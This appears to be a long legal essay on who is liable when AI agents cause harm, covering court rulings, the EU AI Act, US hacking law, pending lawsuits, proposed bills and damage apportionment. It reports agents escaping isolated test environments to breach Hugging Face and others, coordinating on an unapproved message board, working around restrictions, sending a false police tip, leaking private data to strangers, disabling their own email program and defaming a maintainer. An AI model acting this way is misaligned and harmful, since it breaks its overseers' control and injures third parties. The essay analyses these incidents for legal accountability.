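The publishers didn't have to prove fault because they wanted an injunction, not damages. A German claim for damages of this kind generally requires intent or negligence, so the ruling is weaker support for someone like the man who lost $3,000. The ruling is also an interim order from a court of first instance, and Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

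In September, a court in Aachen followed the Munich ruling in a case about Google's AI Mode, which writes full answers to searches. Pfitzer (2026) explains in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that the answers attributed another professor's suspension and criminal conviction to a doctor. The doctor complained twice, and Google declined to act. The court remarked that Google would have discovered the error if it had put his objections to its own AI. This order is interim too, and it relies partly on Google's knowledge of the mistake.

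The Berlin regional court reached a different result on 1 June 2026, in a trademark case about AI texts that named cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), those texts largely repeated the linked search results, so the court treated them as a search format rather than Google's own advertising. The firm thinks both decisions can be right, because the Munich summary went well beyond its sources. An agent that writes to customers in a company's name is even less like a list of links than that summary was, so the Munich reasoning should apply to it quite easily.

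### Mobley v. Workday

Employers often use a vendor's AI to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued one such vendor, Workday, for discrimination based on race, age and disability. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in California, let the case continue on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent. American discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer, and Mobley had alleged that employers handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants.

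The agent in this theory is Workday, a company that people can sue, rather than its software, so the judge didn't need to decide whether a program can be an employee. Employers can still be liable under this theory, because a principal is generally responsible for what its agent does within the delegated task. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 2026, also bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

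The 2024 ruling established only that Workday could be liable if Mobley's allegations were true. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that the court again refused to dismiss claims in June 2026. The judge provisionally approved a group action over age discrimination in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. Workday asked her on 10 November 2026 to break up the group, and Mills gives 9 March 2027 as the hearing date. If Workday succeeds, the applicants will have to sue individually.

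According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features. This argument may help Workday, but it hurts its customers, because older applicants have a stronger claim against an employer if its own settings explain why they were rejected.

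### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act similarly distinguishes vendors from their customers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the refund case, the software company is the provider, the shop is the deployer, and the customer with the boots is neither.

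Most of a deployer's duties concern high-risk systems, a category that includes AI used in recruitment but not AI that handles ordinary refunds. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. The provider has heavier duties, including risk management, technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

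Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

An owner could easily turn an AI agent into a high-risk system without noticing. If a company buys a general office agent and tells it to rank job applicants, the company may become the provider of a recruitment system. The original provider must then cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

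These rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponement covers both Article 25 and the deployer's duties for high-risk systems. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025.

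None of this gives the victim a direct claim for damages. The Munich court called Google a provider under the Act but decided the case under German civil law, because the Act only lets injured people complain to a regulator and doesn't affect their other remedies. A court deciding a negligence claim could still treat a breach of the Act as evidence of carelessness. For example, an employer that was required to assign someone to oversee its recruitment agent, and didn't, would have trouble showing that it took reasonable care.

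### The attack on a software maintainer

The agent that wrote a blog post attacking Shambaugh had a broad job that included blogging, and its owner had not read the post. If a human employee with that job had written such a post about the person who rejected his code, the employer might well have been liable for any defamation, because blogging was part of the job and the post was about the work. A court might treat an employee's purely spiteful post as a frolic, meaning that it fell outside the scope of employment, but an agent has no private grudge to pursue.

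Yao is more cautious about holding the owner liable, and says it depends on how much autonomy the owner knowingly granted and whether he ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer may bear the primary liability if the system could publish damaging claims without limited permissions or a review step. But in this case the owner could have added the review step himself in a few minutes, by asking to see each post before it went out.

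Ayres and Balkin would require people who publish AI-written text to take reasonable steps to check it. They had in mind a person who reads a chatbot's answer and then decides whether to publish it. An owner who lets an agent publish directly has given up that decision, and it would be odd if he owed less care as a result.

Shambaugh would still have to prove defamation, which requires a false statement of fact, not just a harsh opinion. If a court considered him a public figure, he would also have to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. An owner who never read the post could say he knew nothing about it, so the rule gives owners a reason not to look, unless a court decides that letting an agent publish unread posts about real people is itself reckless. Ayres and Balkin's standard of reasonable care would remove that incentive, but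 the existing rule comes from the US Constitution, so a state legislature couldn't simply replace it. Shambaugh would also need to identify the owner, which may be difficult when anyone can run an agent under an invented name.

### Agents that obey strangers

Shambaugh's attacker was doing a job that its owner had given it. *Agents of Chaos* examined what happens when somebody else gives the instructions. Shapira and colleagues set up six agents with OpenClaw, four running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The owners placed very few limits on the agents, which could use any tool, run commands on their machines and edit their own operating instructions.

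The agents did most of what non-owners asked. The requests they refused, including one for help forging an email's sender, were mainly ones that looked openly suspicious. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another disclosed a bank account number, a Social Security number and medical details that the researchers had planted in its owner's mailbox. In a third case, an agent disabled its own email program to protect a non-owner's secret. Its owner had to set the program up again, and the secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

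The researchers judged that their agents could carry out tasks such as sending email but could not reliably recognise when to defer to their owners. An owner who knows this and connects such an agent to a mailbox containing other people's medical details is taking an obvious risk. A small shop may never have heard of the study, but a court could expect a hospital or a bank to know about this kind of failure.

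The comparison with an employee also favours the victims. A receptionist who hands confidential letters to a plausible caller is doing her job carelessly, so her employer is liable. Similarly, an agent whose job is to answer email makes a mistake within that job when it answers the wrong person.

A stranger who deliberately extracts private data is certainly liable, if anyone can find him. But an outsider's deliberate wrong usually doesn't excuse a defendant, such as the owner, who had a duty to guard against exactly that wrong. For example, a bank that leaves its vault open can't blame a theft entirely on the thief.

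Shapira and colleagues leave open whether responsibility for such a leak lies with the person who requested the emails or with whoever created the agent without adequate safeguards. The owner is also a candidate, because he chose what the agent could reach and whom it could answer. When the owner is the only victim, as with the disabled email program, his own choices are a reason to reduce what he can recover. He could sue the stranger or the developer, but either might point out that he had given the agent free access to the machine.

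## Unlawful acts that nobody intended

During an Anthropic test in July 2026, the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. In Pennsylvania it is an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. A person who sent the same tip as a prank would have committed that offence. In this case probably nobody did, because a model has no state of mind that the law recognises, and nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic wanted the tip sent or knew about it at the time.

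Many crimes and some civil claims depend on what the defendant actually knew or wanted. The law can attribute knowledge and intentions to a company, but only through people. American courts have attributed employees' intentions to their employers in criminal cases since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), but an AI agent isn't an employee.

Existing law covers a requester who wanted the unlawful result, since the innocent-agent doctrine makes a man guilty of theft if he sends an unwitting child to take a purse. Liability is harder to assign when everyone behind the agent wanted something lawful.

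### The 2026 testing incidents

The largest such case, the July attack on Hugging Face, began when OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it days later, from Hugging Face.

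Estimates of the number of agents vary because some only helped with coordination. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the research nonprofit METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 carried out the attack. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July and called the incident "unprecedented". Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that, days later, two members of Congress proposed requiring developers to be able to shut a model down immediately.

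California's attorney general says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. The other targets included the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Australian government websites. Stanciuc adds that OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. In one case the agents gained administrator access to important systems at OpenAI.

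Anthropic has had similar trouble. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that models from both companies had escaped from tests and breached other organisations. On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described Claude's unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One of the incidents was the false police tip. It had been marked as spam, but *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported that the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

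In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was the developer, requester and owner, because it built the models, set the task and ran the agents. Much of the uncertainty about liability for agents comes from several companies blaming one another. That does not arise here, but the problem of intent remains.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, element by element

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal hacking law in the United States. One of its broadest offences is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, and obtaining information by doing so. Most elements of this offence are easy to find in the Hugging Face breach.

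| Element | In the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| A person or company accessed a computer | The agents did. OpenAI was running them, so a court might well treat the access as OpenAI's, as courts have done with companies whose programs copy websites |
| It was a "protected" computer, which covers almost anything connected to the internet | Hugging Face's servers qualify |
| The access was unauthorised | Hugging Face had not agreed to it |
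| The access yielded information | According to a lawsuit against OpenAI, the agents obtained confidential data |
| The access was intentional | OpenAI meant the agents to stay inside the test environment |

The original 1984 version of this offence said "knowingly". Congress changed the word to "intentionally" two years later to exclude people who access someone else's files by mistake. OpenAI's agents hardly acted by mistake. METR quoted reasoning in which some of them described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". Those words would be excellent evidence of intent if a human hacker had written them in a diary, but in an agent's log they are better evidence that someone monitoring the agents could have stopped them.

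The closest precedent is probably *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He tried to keep it from slowing the machines down, but he misjudged how fast it would spread, and computers at universities and military sites crashed. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though he hadn't meant to do any damage, because the law at the time required intent only for the access. So a person who deliberately sends software into other people's computers can't avoid liability by saying it behaved unpredictably there. OpenAI's case is different because the company wanted its agents to stay out of other people's computers.

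A prosecutor might reply that after enough escapes, OpenAI must have known that there would be another. Criminal law does sometimes treat people as knowing a result if they were practically certain that their conduct would cause it, but this normally concerns a particular act. A construction company that builds towers for thirty years can be almost certain that one of its workers will eventually die in a fall, but nobody would say that it knowingly killed him. The Act also requires intent, which is usually more than knowledge. The case would look very different if OpenAI's staff had watched the agents attacking Hugging Face and let them carry on.

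The Act also has offences for damaging computers. Some cover reckless or even accidental damage, but only if the access was intentional. The remaining one requires somebody to knowingly send a program or command and intentionally cause the damage. A company that recklessly deploys its agents therefore seems to fall outside all of them.

Hugging Face could sue under the Act to recover its losses, but it would also have to prove a violation, including intent. Losses usually have to come to at least $5,000 in a year, and investigating a breach on this scale would easily cost more than that. The Act also rules out claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, so Hugging Face would have to rely on ordinary negligence law to argue that OpenAI had built its agents carelessly.

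With everyday agents, the claim may fail even earlier, on authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who was allowed to use a database did not exceed his authorised access by searching it for an improper purpose. The refund agent was allowed to open the file it leaked, so the leak probably wouldn't violate the Act even if someone at the shop had intended it. In the fitness-class incident, the gym's software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it is doubtful that the agent got past any barrier.

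### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Hugging Face does not appear to have sued OpenAI, but a legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), did so in a San Francisco court on 29 September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to go ahead because the obvious plaintiff was taking no action. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

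LASST relies on California's hacking statute, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes it to be accessed. This should be easier to satisfy than the federal law because it requires knowledge rather than intent. The phrase "causes to be accessed" also describes fairly well what a company does when it runs an agent that breaks into a computer.

LASST still has to prove OpenAI's knowledge. Its most useful allegation is that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, three days before the agents turned to Hugging Face's private data. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. Proving this would show that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving, but not necessarily that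 it knew they were entering anyone else's computers.

A court could overcome that difference by applying the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. That would require evidence that OpenAI's staff thought outside break-ins were highly likely and chose not to check.

LASST also invokes AB 316, California's bar on the defence that an AI acted autonomously. This may help less than it appears to, because LASST must prove knowledge as part of its case. OpenAI therefore doesn't need a defence on that point and can argue, without mentioning autonomy, that LASST hasn't proved it. A court could read AB 316 more broadly, on the ground that OpenAI was ignorant of the attack largely because its agents were acting autonomously. But the statute preserves evidence about foreseeability, which suggests that the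 legislature didn't mean to make every developer responsible for whatever its agents know.

LASST may also not be entitled to sue. It brought the claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. LASST argues that it meets this requirement because its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the breach. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this might be enough. LASST is seeking its legal fees and a court order against further unauthorised access, but not damages.

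California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about its testing. The state doesn't have to show any loss of its own. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a community's health, safety or comfort, and the state can prove one without showing that anybody intended a break-in. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was hazardous. The plaintiffs didn't have to prove that the companies knew about any particular poisoned child. The state could similarly argue that OpenAI knew its tests were dangerous, whether or not it foresaw that Hugging Face would be the victim.

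OpenAI can reply that lead paint was in a great many homes, while its agents entered the systems of particular organisations, which can bring their own claims. Courts elsewhere have been wary of extending nuisance law. In 2021, for example, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a company's marketing of opioids.

The state wants OpenAI to stop the harm, give up some of its gains and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each loss of control counts as one, 80 incidents would cost OpenAI $200,000, a very small sum for the company. The total could be very large if the court instead counts each person misled by a statement about safety.

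What OpenAI's staff knew before the attack matters in both cases, and most of the evidence is inside the company. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says the state is singling it out over a problem that every major lab faces. Other labs having the same problem could be relevant to whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable, although courts have long accepted that a whole industry can be careless. Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling by early December.

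### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Senator Josh Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue" agents on 30 September. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he argued that agents are products and that people who make them recklessly should be responsible when the agents shut down a bank or a hospital's emergency room. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that hacking law could fall short because it requires proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote for human offenders.

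By the next day, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes as covering both the operators and the developers of agents. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, sets out a separate test for each:

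- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that its agent was able to hack.

In both cases the liability would be criminal as well as civil, and state attorneys general could bring cases alongside the federal government.

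The developer's test would remove the main obstacle in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills, so it could hardly deny knowing that they could hack. The dispute would be about safeguards. LASST alleges that OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous hacking. OpenAI could answer that testing a model's full ability requires turning the filters off. That seems a fair answer about the filters, but turning them off makes the isolation of the test environment far more important, and that isolation failed.

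The condition about knowledge would exclude very few developers. Any model that is good at writing software can probably find flaws in it too, and every large developer knows this. So in practice, a developer's liability would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. This is close to ordinary negligence, but with criminal penalties. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. That threat might work on people who would treat a fine as a cost of business, since insurance can't cover a prison sentence. But American criminal law usually requires something worse than ordinary carelessness for a prison sentence, and safeguards often look less reasonable after an attack than before it. Congress could meet this objection by requiring recklessness for the crime while letting carelessness remain enough for the civil claim.

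The operator's test is harder to assess because accounts of it differ. 葉 reports that the operator must know what the agent would do, whereas Roll Call describes Hawley's plan as making users liable for reckless deployment. Suppose a firm's agent has broken into a supplier's website twice, and the firm gives it a third task without any new limits. The firm is reckless, but it doesn't know that the agent will break in again, so it might not be liable under a strict knowledge test. An operator with no warning signs would not be liable under either version.

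### Inferring fault from design choices

Other proposals would leave the offences as they are and change how courts find the missing state of mind. *Operational Agency* describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a comprehensive report on market trends. The request is lawful, but CreatorBot launches sub-agents that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request is too general to count as an act of copying. She has no specific knowledge of the infringement and no practical ability to supervise it, so the usual ways of holding one person responsible for another's infringement also tend to fail. The developer can argue that it supplied a general tool with many lawful uses.

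Under the proposal, a court would examine three observable features of the system as proxies for what the law normally looks for in a person. How the agent pursues goals is a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences is a proxy for foresight, and its safety design is a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then draw a graph of how the people, companies and AI systems influenced one another, and use it to trace these features back to the humans who chose them. The agent would never become a legal person or be the one at fault.

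In the Hugging Face case, the first two features would show that the agents pursued a break-in over many steps and that some of them described it as wrong. Safety design would lead to more useful questions, such as who approved the isolation of the test environment, who was watching the agents, and who decided to resume on 7 July. The answers could identify someone who was careless, or possibly reckless.

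They would be much less likely to identify anyone who intended the attack. An agent can pursue a subgoal that none of its developers wanted, so its apparent purpose is poor evidence of theirs. Ayres and Balkin suggest that courts presume an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, which raises a further problem in criminal cases. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court ruled that a judge may not tell a jury to presume that a defendant intended the ordinary consequences of his own voluntary acts. It would be strange if prosecutors could presume more about a developer's intent from its software's acts than about a defendant's intent from his own. A jury may still infer intent from the evidence, and *Operational Agency* avoids this objection because it proposes a way of organising evidence. The proposal seems most useful for proving carelessness or recklessness,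 and least useful for proving intent.

### Is existing law enough?

According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks both prefer existing liability law to new rules, and Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Eastland reports that President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not say what would happen if they didn't.

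Bessent's statement describes the law as he would like it to be. At present, creators are liable only if the victim can also prove something like carelessness, a defect or intent. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm. Anthropic apparently agrees. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports the company's warning that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

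Gabriel Weil goes further, arguing that in some cases nobody would be liable. Ohm's position is in between. He told the Senate that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, and that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair and deceptive practices could hold AI companies to account. But he also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. These views are consistent because existing civil law can hold careless developers liable, and strict liability would cover careful ones too.

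A variation on the police tip illustrates Weil's problem better than the Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI's critics can easily name precautions that it should have taken. Suppose the tip had named a real man, the police had held him for two nights, and Anthropic had followed the best known testing practice. Nobody would have knowingly made a false report. A claim for malicious prosecution requires malice, and many states protect people who report crimes to the police from defamation claims unless they knew that the report was false, or something close to it. A negligence claim would fail because Anthropic was careful. The man would probably get nothing, although he could have sued a human employee who had sent the same lie on purpose.

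Cases like this are probably uncommon for now, since most of the known incidents involved a fairly obvious weakness, such as a test with live access to the internet. As developers fix those weaknesses, everybody will have been careful in a larger share of the remaining incidents.

Congress could fix the law, at least for hacking, without making accidents a crime. It could keep the intent requirement for the existing crimes but drop it from the civil claim. Hugging Face could then recover its costs from whoever ran the agents by proving that the agents got in without permission. One objection is that agents visit websites constantly, and a website's owner might call any unwelcome visit unauthorised. The $5,000 minimum would exclude most trivial claims, and Congress could limit the rule to agents that get past a password or a similar barrier.

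## Dividing damages among several liable parties

OpenAI was the requester, developer and owner in the attack on Hugging Face, so it has no other party to share the damages with. More often, these are different parties and several of them have been careless. A court then has to decide how much each one pays, and who bears the loss if one of them has no money.

Suppose a property company runs an agent that controls the heating in an apartment building. In January, a tenant who is going away for two weeks asks the agent to cut her bill as much as possible, although the company has warned her that the pipes freeze easily. The agent shuts off the boiler for the whole building. A pipe bursts and ruins $100,000 of stock in the bookshop downstairs. A jury puts 20 per cent of the fault on the tenant, who ignored the warning, and 30 per cent on the developer, whose agent had no minimum temperature.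 It puts the other 50 per cent on the property company, which gave the agent the boiler controls when it needed only the thermostats. The property company is insolvent and has no insurance.

### Who bears the missing $50,000

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The tenant owes $20,000 and the developer $30,000. The bookseller does not receive the property company's $50,000, so he collects half of his loss.

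Under joint and several liability, he can collect the full $100,000 from any one of them, and he will probably choose the developer. The developer can then seek contribution, which means asking the others to repay their shares. It gets $20,000 from the tenant and nothing from the property company, so it ends up paying $80,000 although it was only 30 per cent at fault. A defendant who was only 1 per cent at fault could be in the same position.

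Some states reallocate an insolvent party's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The tenant is 20% at fault and the developer 30%, so the tenant takes on $20,000 of the missing $50,000 and the developer takes on $30,000. The tenant then pays $40,000 in total and the developer $60,000.

| Rule | Bookseller collects | Tenant finally pays | Developer finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
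| Several liability | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with contribution by fault | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with reallocation by fault | $100,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |

In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California appeals court divided the shortfall in proportion to fault rather than equally, so shares of 10 and 40 per cent became 20 and 80 per cent. But contribution doesn't always follow fault. Under a model law that many states have adopted at least in part, each defendant's "pro rata" share is equal, according to Open Casebook's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)*. With three liable parties, the tenant would owe a third of the damages despite having only a fifth of the fault.

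American states disagree so much about these rules that the American Law Institute (2000), whose summaries of the common law often guide courts, set out several alternative "tracks" in its restatement on apportionment. One is a compromise that makes a defendant jointly liable only if its fault passes a threshold. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *2007 Minnesota Statutes* (2007) sets the threshold at fault greater than 50 per cent, with exceptions for intentional torts and common plans, among others. That rule would not help the bookseller, because the developer is well below the threshold and the property company, at exactly 50 per cent, doesn't pass it. California distinguishes by type of loss instead, so defendants there are generally jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills or ruined stock, but only severally liable for pain and suffering.

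Thresholds make it more important to know whose share of the fault includes the agent's mistakes. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64 per cent put the employer over the state's 60 per cent threshold. If a court treated an agent like an employee, the owner would likewise take on any share that jurors would have given the agent.

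Arizona abolished joint and several liability in most cases from 1988, because solvent defendants who were barely at fault had been paying for insolvent ones. Myers, in *Tort "Reform" in Arizona*, objected that the change was about as unjust as the old rule, since the plaintiff now bears the loss when a defendant is insolvent. The older rule seems fairer to a victim like the bookseller, who did nothing wrong. Somebody has to absorb the $50,000, and the developer was at least careless. Reallocation is fairer still between the defendants, because the result doesn't depend on which of them the bookseller sues. It is hard on the tenant, though, who may not have $40,000. A legislature could reasonably exempt individuals with a small share of the fault.

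Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a victim can hold two or more businesses jointly and severally liable if they are all liable under it for the same damage. A manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party, such as a careless owner, contributed to the damage.

### When the victim is partly at fault

Suppose instead that the bookseller ignored a low-temperature alarm. The jury puts 10 per cent of the fault on him, reduces the tenant's share to 10 per cent, and leaves the other shares unchanged.

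Comparative negligence reduces the plaintiff's damages by his own share of the fault, so he can claim at most $90,000. Under several liability, he collects $10,000 from the tenant and $30,000 from the developer, for a total of $40,000. Under joint and several liability, he can collect the whole $90,000 from the developer.

Reallocation is more complicated here because the bookseller is also at fault. Zavos argues that California requires all remaining parties, including the plaintiff, to share an insolvent party's portion in proportion to their fault. The bookseller, tenant and developer would split the missing $50,000 in the ratio 10 to 10 to 30, so the bookseller would bear $10,000 of it and collect $80,000. A California court upheld a similar division in *Ambriz v. Kress* (1983), where the driver bringing the claim was 20 per cent at fault and a defendant 10 per cent, so the driver bore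 twice as much of the shortfall.

Under contributory negligence, any fault bars a victim's claim, so the bookseller gets nothing. Only a few states, including Maryland, still use this rule. Most states have adopted modified comparative negligence, which bars a claim if the victim's share of the fault reaches a threshold of 50 or 51 per cent. If the threshold is 50, a victim who is 49 per cent at fault can claim $51,000 of a $100,000 loss and one who is 50 per cent at fault can claim nothing, although no jury can measure fault precisely enough to distinguish the two.

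### Settling with one defendant

Most claims settle before anyone assigns percentages of fault, but the rules still affect what a claim is worth. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, consider a victim with a claim against two equally blameworthy defendants and a 50 per cent chance of winning against each. In a case with a $100,000 loss and two solvent defendants, an agent's developer and its owner, such a claim would be worth $50,000 on average under several liability, because the victim has an even chance of collecting $50,000 from each.

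Under joint and several liability, a victim who wins against either defendant can collect the full damages. If the two results are independent, the victim has a 75 per cent chance of winning against at least one, and the claim is worth $75,000. The claim is also harder to settle. To match $75,000, each defendant would have to offer about $37,500. But if the developer settles for that amount, the claim against the owner falls to $62,500. With an even chance of losing at trial, the owner expects to pay only $31,250 there, and so would rather go to trial than settle. The developer would do the same if the owner settled first.

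If the victim will either win against both defendants or lose against both, joint and several liability adds nothing to the value of the claim, and it can encourage settlement when legal costs are low. In cases about agents, the outcomes against the two defendants are probably only partly linked. The evidence of who granted the agent its access has little to do with the evidence about its design, but both claims may fail if nobody can show what the agent did.

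### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, requires courts to divide fault between the developers and deployers of automated systems according to how much each was at fault. This rule applies when somebody sues under the state's anti-discrimination laws over a decision that such a system materially influenced. The law covers decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as hiring, lending, housing, insurance and health care. It replaces an earlier AI act that never took effect.

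Derek Mobley's dispute with Workday shows why dividing damages might be useful. Workday says that its customers configure the screening features, and a customer could answer that Workday designed them. Under Colorado's rule, both arguments could be partly right, and each company could be liable for part of the damages. The law also voids most contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination.

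The rule is narrow in several ways:

- It covers discrimination claims only, so it would not apply to the burst pipe, the leaked spreadsheet or the deleted database at PocketOS.
- It creates no new right to sue. Applicants have to use existing discrimination law, and only the attorney general can enforce the new duties to disclose information and offer human review.
- It does not create joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows. Colorado has generally used several liability for injuries since 1986, so a rejected applicant might well lose the share of an insolvent employer.
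- A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, advertised, configured or contracted for.

The last of these limits is the most important for agents. It doesn't protect a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, but it might protect one that sells a general office agent if an employer tells the agent to rank applicants and nothing in the marketing or the contract suggested that use. The employer would then face the claim alone. A model developer may not count as a developer under the law if somebody built its model into a hiring tool without its actual knowledge. So makers of more open-ended products are less likely to share the fault.

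Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the law applies to organisations of any size, including small employers and nonprofits. The attorney general was still drafting the detailed rules in October. In a US Chamber of Commerce submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained that businesses had only an informal assurance that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

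The law does not specify how to measure relative fault. American courts generally look at how risky each party's conduct was, what the party knew about the risk, and how closely the conduct was connected to the harm. *Operational Agency* would judge a user by what people knew, or could have known, about how the AI behaves, and would treat a developer as knowing of any risk its own system had flagged. If the heating agent's log included "pipes may freeze", the developer's share would go up. If the agent had also shown that line to the tenant and she had told it to carry on, her share should go up instead.

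### How mock jurors divide the blame

In American trials, jurors usually choose these percentages, and some may want to blame the software. In November 2026, Nguyen and four colleagues published an experiment on this, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. They recruited 199 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and taught them a simplified version of negligence law. Each participant judged two of four scenarios, for a total of 398 sets of answers. In every scenario, the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who used an AI system and the company that developed and deployed it.

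| Scenario | What happened | Answers giving the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan shared cloned recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer used one to trick her husband into paying a ransom | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition followed an AI system's diet and a friend's advice to fast, ignoring the system's warning to see a doctor | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long passages for strangers | 39.6% |
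| Data loss | An AI system that was asked to fix a restaurant's slow website deleted another shop's records from a shared server | 37.1% |

Participants in the experiment first divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned some of the rules on apportionment and answered once more, while a calculator converted their percentages into money.

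About 36 per cent of participants (69 of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both scenarios) assigned some fault to the AI system at least once. This was more common in the two scenarios where the company's system had clearly contributed to the harm. People who saw everyday AI systems as more humanlike were barely more inclined to blame the AI.

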